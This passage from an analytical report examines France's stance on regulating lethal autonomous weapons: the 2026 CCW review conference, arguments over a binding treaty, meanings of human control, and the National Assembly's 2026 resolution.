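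According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the French delegate praised the report for its "clear prohibitions" and for confirming the two-tier approach. The delegate from Brazil, which had led the 2025 statement, complained that the final version had diluted the prohibitions and did not recognise the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. France had included that ban in its own list in 2024.

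The French delegate also named subjects that needed more work, including legal reviews of modified systems, testing, accountability in practice, and limits on a weapon's ability to modify the parameters of its own mission. These limits are the most distinctive part of France's proposal, and since 2021 France has used them to separate forbidden weapons from permitted ones. The December 2025 draft addressed them as a measure of human control. By France's own account the adopted report does not, but France accepted it as a consensus text.

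France was similarly flexible about the next step. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa all called for a mandate to negotiate, and Brazil said that merely extending the existing talks would be unacceptable. France's delegate said that the new mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations", then added that views differed and that France would work for a mandate everyone could accept. With Belgium, Germany and Singapore, France had circulated a paper setting out the options, including the extension that Brazil rejected. France did not necessarily support every option listed, but it was acting more as a broker than as an advocate.

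### Two more years

The Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday the 21st. Russia objected to observers, including the European Union, taking part, so delegates had to hold much of the week's discussion informally. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

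The parties agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument on LAWS and left open whether it would be legally binding. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that some countries had refused to "negotiate" an instrument but had finally agreed to "élaborer" (draw up) one. AFP's account, in Le Quotidien's *Un accord vers un possible encadrement international sur les «robots tueurs»* (2026), also quotes him as saying that the talks will have to establish which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

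This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, under which the GGE formulated only "elements" of an instrument. The parties have now agreed to work on the instrument itself, following the two-tier approach that France has promoted. Yet the result could be a political declaration, and any party will still be able to block a protocol in 2028. Stop Killer Robots told AFP that the mandate was watered down and did not really open the way to a binding instrument.

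Neither news report quotes a French delegate or describes France's part in the final bargaining, so its position at the conference can only be inferred. The outcome fits what France had said in September, that it wanted the work to continue on the basis of the GGE's report, preferably as negotiations, under a mandate that no one would block.

### Which treaty France supports

"A binding treaty" can mean three different things, and France's answer is not the same for each.

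France opposes a ban on all autonomous weapons in the broad UN sense. It has never supported one, and in 2024 it said that weapons that are not fully autonomous do not need to be banned. A ban would outlaw systems that France wants to keep the option of using.

Since 2024, France has wanted a legally binding text banning fully autonomous weapons. It renounced these weapons in 2019 and asked other states to do the same in 2021.

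France supports a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, provided that states negotiate it within the CCW. But it has not insisted that any agreement be binding. It helped to draft non-binding texts in 2017 and 2025, and in 2026 it joined a consensus that leaves open whether the outcome will be binding. If the talks produce only a political declaration in 2028, nothing in France's record suggests that it would refuse to sign.

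## What do the critics want France to change, and how does France answer?

France's critics want it to insist on binding rules, to negotiate them without Russia if necessary, and to guarantee that a person can really stop a weapon before it kills. The government has answered some of these demands. Other replies come from deputies of President Macron's party, who defended French doctrine in the National Assembly in 2026 but did not speak for the government. They were responding to a resolution calling for a binding treaty, which Pribetich and other Socialist deputies tabled on 5 May.

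### Why have a treaty at all?

In March 2018 Parly announced a research programme on artificial intelligence for combat aircraft, which France's procurement agency would run with the manufacturers Dassault Aviation and Thales. She promised that the programme would keep a human in the decision loop. On 3 April the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), as Stop Killer Robots then called itself, wrote to ask her how it would do so. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, said French policy left the campaign "confused". Macron had just insisted on human decisions in his *Wired* interview, yet France would not support a treaty to require them. Wareham dismissed the Franco-German declaration and code of conduct as half-measures and asked for national legislation as well as a treaty.

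By her account, French officials said they refused because one "cannot ban something that does not exist" and because autonomous weapons might aim more accurately than weapons under human control.

France has dropped the first reason. It now proposes to ban fully autonomous weapons, which its own ethics committee thought in 2021 did not yet exist. The argument against banning weapons before they exist was never strong, since states banned blinding lasers in 1995 before anyone had used them on a battlefield. It also depended on how the weapons were defined. LAWS in the broad UN sense have existed for decades, and in July 2026 Michel Guiniot, of the far-right Rassemblement national, cited the Ukrainian embassy as saying that lethal robots had been operating in the war since 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 80*, 2026).

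France still makes the accuracy argument, but now to justify keeping partially autonomous weapons rather than to oppose a treaty. Jeangène Vilmer, who attended the first three years of the Geneva talks with the French delegation, defended this reasoning in 2022. Many opponents hold that letting a machine decide whom to kill is always wrong, even if doing so would spare civilians. He replied that human dignity depends more on what a bombardment does than on who or what carries it out. In his view, the carpet bombing of Aleppo, which humans ordered and flew, was worse than a robot's strike on a warship in mid-ocean would be. Soldiers break the law of war too, so he would require machines to respect it at least as well as people would in the same circumstances.

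Fortin, Jeannerod and colleagues argued in a January 2024 opinion article that an algorithm cannot grasp the value of a human life, so letting it choose to kill crosses a moral line. They represent four organisations in the campaign, including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International France.

More accurate machines would not settle this disagreement, because one side's objection isn't about accuracy. The warship is also a convenient example, because it has no civilians near it. It tells us little about a drone looking for soldiers in a town. Jeangène Vilmer accepted this, and proposed a code of conduct that would confine autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, in settings where they are unlikely to meet civilians. A weapon in doubt would hold its fire. Those limits would leave little room for weapons that hunt people, which Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the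 next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for prohibiting outright. French doctrine contains no such general limits, so on this point one of its best-known defenders is closer to the campaign than to his government. However, he wanted the code to be non-binding, because he thought a preventive ban was illusory while the great powers opposed it.

Accuracy is an argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but a weak one against binding rules in general, because a treaty can permit the accurate weapons and restrict the rest.

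The argument has since moved to how much new law a treaty should contain. Le Grip, who led the presidential party's side in the June 2026 debate, denied that there was a legal vacuum. She argued that IHL already applies in full, so a new instrument only needs to spell out what IHL requires of autonomous weapons. Pribetich replied that there is a gap over responsibility. If an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, the fault may lie with the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the operator, but a criminal court generally has to find intent or negligence in a particular person. Jeangène Vilmer thought that involving several parties would make responsibility harder to establish, though not impossible.

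French doctrine deals with part of this by making commanders answerable for the missions they assign. But the doctrine applies only to French forces, and holding other states to the same standard would require a treaty or laws of their own. Le Grip did not dispute the need for a binding instrument, but she and Pribetich disagreed, mainly about where states should negotiate it and which weapons it should cover.

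### Should France negotiate without Russia?

Shortly after the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 152 votes in favour, Fortin and colleagues urged France to support treaty talks outside the CCW. They called this "the only realistic way" to get strong rules soon, because Russia and India had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Un traité mondial est nécessaire pour combattre la menace des armes autonomes* (2026), published four days before the November conference, renewed the call for a global treaty.

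France answers that the CCW includes the states able to build these weapons. Le Grip added that a treaty binds only the states that sign it, so one without the main military powers would achieve little. She also said that a parallel process would divert diplomats from Geneva. Her party colleague Vincent Ledoux feared that only countries already convinced would join an ambitious treaty, and that joining would put them at a strategic disadvantage.

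This answer is weaker than it seems, because a CCW protocol also binds only the states that consent to it. Russia could help to weaken the text and then refuse to join. The CCW's real advantage is that the military powers take part in the negotiations, which might make them readier to accept the result, though after more than a decade of talks this is still hypothetical.

Saintoul called the French position hypocritical. He said everyone knows that Russia will refuse, so France can insist on the CCW and blame someone else when nothing happens. He wanted governments to discuss openly whether states that reject regulation would win every war. His charge of hypocrisy is hard to prove, because a government that sincerely preferred a universal treaty would behave in much the same way. But his question about military advantage is fair, and insisting that the powers must be present does not answer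 it.

### What landmines and cluster munitions show

Fortin and colleagues base their case on the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. They argue that these treaties led more than 100 countries to stop the weapons' proliferation, made exports harder, and served as a warning to manufacturers, their financiers and potential users.

France accepted real limits on its own forces when it joined both treaties, even though the United States, Russia and China joined neither. It knew that its most powerful potential adversaries had not accepted the same limits, so it can hardly argue that a weapons treaty is pointless without the great powers.

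The precedents give less reason to hope that a treaty will restrain states that stay out of it. Fortin and colleagues point out that Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined the cluster munitions treaty, both used the weapons in their war and that this caused "a flurry of concern", though evidently not enough to stop them. Even members may reconsider when they feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the mine treaty.

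Autonomous weapons would also be harder to police than mines. Officials can count a stockpile of mines and watch it being destroyed, but the difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update. Pierre Fossier, the scientific director of Thales, told Pribetich that building a crude LAWS takes only limited means. Armies also expect to rely more and more on autonomy, whereas many of those that gave up mines could manage without them.

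The comparison supports the critics on one point, that willing states can bind themselves and put political pressure on others. It gives much less reason to expect that a treaty would restrain Russia. Whether such a treaty is worth having depends on what one expects the CCW to produce by 2028.

### A way round the veto inside the CCW

By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots cared less about the forum, writing that the exact route was "less important than starting the process itself". It pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets one or more states propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who then consults all the parties. If a majority of them agrees (currently 65 of 128), the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every state.

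This would meet France's objection to a rival forum, because the talks would take place under the CCW and the military powers could attend. The 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate, including France, would be enough.

The proposal would fail, though, if two of those states changed their minds, and a government that is ready to negotiate may not be ready to do so over Russia's objections. A majority can also only open the conference, and opponents who attended could still try to stop it from adopting a protocol. Even so, trying the Article 8 route would show whether France mainly objects to leaving the CCW or to overriding its most reluctant members. France's search in September 2026 for a mandate acceptable to everyone suggests the latter.

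Deputies wanted to use both forums. In June the Assembly's European affairs committee rejected Le Grip's amendments to tie the resolution more closely to the CCW. The resolution asks the government to promote negotiations there, but also calls for an international conference of like-minded states. Le Grip objected that such a conference would have no clear legal basis. Pribetich compared it to a coalition of the willing, which would build on the CCW's work in Geneva when talks there were stuck.

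### "Effective" or "appropriate" control

The draft resolution described France as committed to "effective" human control over any decision to use lethal force. Le Grip wanted to replace "effective" with "appropriate" because she thought "effective" implied that a human had to intervene directly and continuously during a mission. She explained that France's position in Geneva is that the degree and timing of control depend on the system, the mission and the context. Control includes work done in advance, such as checking data, evaluating the system and setting limits on where and for how long it may operate, and more of this early control allows the system more autonomy later.

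Pribetich opposed the change, and the committee rejected it. Control is effective, in his view, only if the person:

- understands well enough how the system works and where its limits are;
- can monitor its results and detect errors;
- has the time and means to intervene;
- has the power to change, ignore or stop what it does.

He supported his argument with the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of certain high-risk systems. The act is only an analogy, because it does not apply to military systems.

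Le Grip exaggerated what the word demands. Pribetich told the foreign affairs committee in July that human authority must be able to halt a system before any use of lethal force. A supervisor who watches a weapon and can stop it passes that test without intervening continuously. But the test is still much stricter than French doctrine, which can accept the drone that keeps hunting tanks after jamming. That drone would fail Pribetich's test, however carefully its commander had limited the mission. A ship's gun that leaves its crew only a few seconds to react might fail too.

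Critics worry that without such a test, control becomes a formality. In their 2020 report, which Pribetich quotes, Gouttefarde and de Ganay warned that human combatants might gradually disappear from some critical functions. In the July debate, Saintoul cited the Israeli researcher Ori Schwarz and said that Israeli personnel in Gaza had sometimes taken only twenty seconds to approve strikes that software had proposed. That software was not a LAWS, but the example shows that a person can be in the loop and still exercise very little judgement. This is a problem for "appropriate" control and for any definition of "effective" control that ignores the time available.

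Keeping the word was a modest victory for Pribetich. The word appears in a recital, which contains reasons but no demands, and the four conditions from his speeches are not in the text.

### Limits on use or on research

France wants to regulate how armies use autonomy while leaving scientists free to study it. Le Grip proposed to write this into the resolution, citing the Defence Ethics Committee's 2025 opinion. She argued that restrictions on research would harm French competitiveness and make it harder for the armed forces to anticipate threats. She thought Europe already tended to regulate too heavily.

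Pribetich, a former researcher, agreed that France must understand what less scrupulous states are building. But he said if governments ask laboratories to develop autonomous weapons, they will get killer robots. He therefore wanted some limits on research too, and said many scientists in private firms would be relieved not to receive such assignments. The committee sided with him and rejected the amendment. Pribetich did not explain how to decide which research to limit, which would be difficult because the same work on machine vision can serve a delivery robot or a missile.

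French scientists had considered a different kind of restraint more than a decade earlier. *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014), a report by CERNA, a commission on research ethics in digital science, covers armed robots among other subjects. The commission, whose members included the roboticist Raja Chatila and the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, thought it pointless to set new ethical norms that technology might soon overtake, and preferred to make ethics part of everyday research. Its recommendations on autonomy deal with matters such as how operators take back control, decisions a robot makes without their knowledge, and how to trace and explain what it did.

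Engineers need answers to these questions under any treaty, and several reappear in the conditions France later attached to partially autonomous weapons. But advice to researchers cannot stop a ministry from ordering a weapon. Because the report is collective, it also doesn't show what Chatila or Ganascia personally thinks about delegating lethal decisions or about French policy.

### What the deputies agreed on

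The most important amendment of June 2026 passed with Pribetich's support. The original resolution used the broad UN definition of a LAWS. Le Grip warned that this definition could cover missile defences and targeting aids that French forces already use or are developing. The committee therefore added that the definition excludes systems with autonomous functions under human control, whose regulated use "remains conceivable".

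The sponsors' own wording allowed for this. *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026), an article on the state's public information site Vie publique, quotes their May proposal as defining autonomy by a system's ability to determine how it acts, and perhaps even to give itself a mission or depart from the original intention. That description is close to the French category of fully autonomous weapons, but very different from the UN wording in the same proposal.

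The amendment protects French doctrine, but it creates a problem for a two-tier treaty, which has to regulate partially autonomous weapons and cannot do so if they fall outside its scope. France's 2024 proposal avoids this problem by starting from a broad definition. On a strict reading of the amendment, the deputies asked for a narrower treaty than their government did.

The committee also deleted the paragraph urging EU institutions to work for negotiations, although the title still called for a common European position. It voted to delete a related request that the government put the subject on the EU's agenda, but that request remains in the separately printed text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne en faveur d’un traité juridiquement contraignant* (2026). The Rassemblement national, which supports human control over lethal force, wanted French diplomats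 to lead rather than the EU.

One new demand in the resolution, for a "public and transparent" clarification of France's position on autonomy in lethal weapons, had broad support. Le Grip withdrew an amendment in favour of this wording, though she maintained that France already had a structured doctrine. Wareham had asked Parly for much the same clarification eight years earlier.

On 15 July the foreign affairs committee adopted the resolution with no votes against. It had first added "lethal" to the title, so that the treaty would not cover support equipment, and updated the reference to the GGE's rolling text. The Assemblée nationale minutes list only twelve committee members present. The parties had different reasons for voting in favour. Guiniot saw the resolution as a defence of existing French policy, while Saintoul hoped it would lead to talks on automation in all weapons, including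 nuclear ones. Charlotte Parmentier-Lecocq, of the centre-right Horizons group, made her support conditional on keeping the protection for partial autonomy.

The text was due to become final unless someone requested a debate in the full Assembly within fifteen clear days of its publication. It is unconfirmed whether the resolution became final. Even if it did, it would not bind the government. Pribetich described it to his colleagues as an indication to the executive, which would remain in charge of the negotiations.
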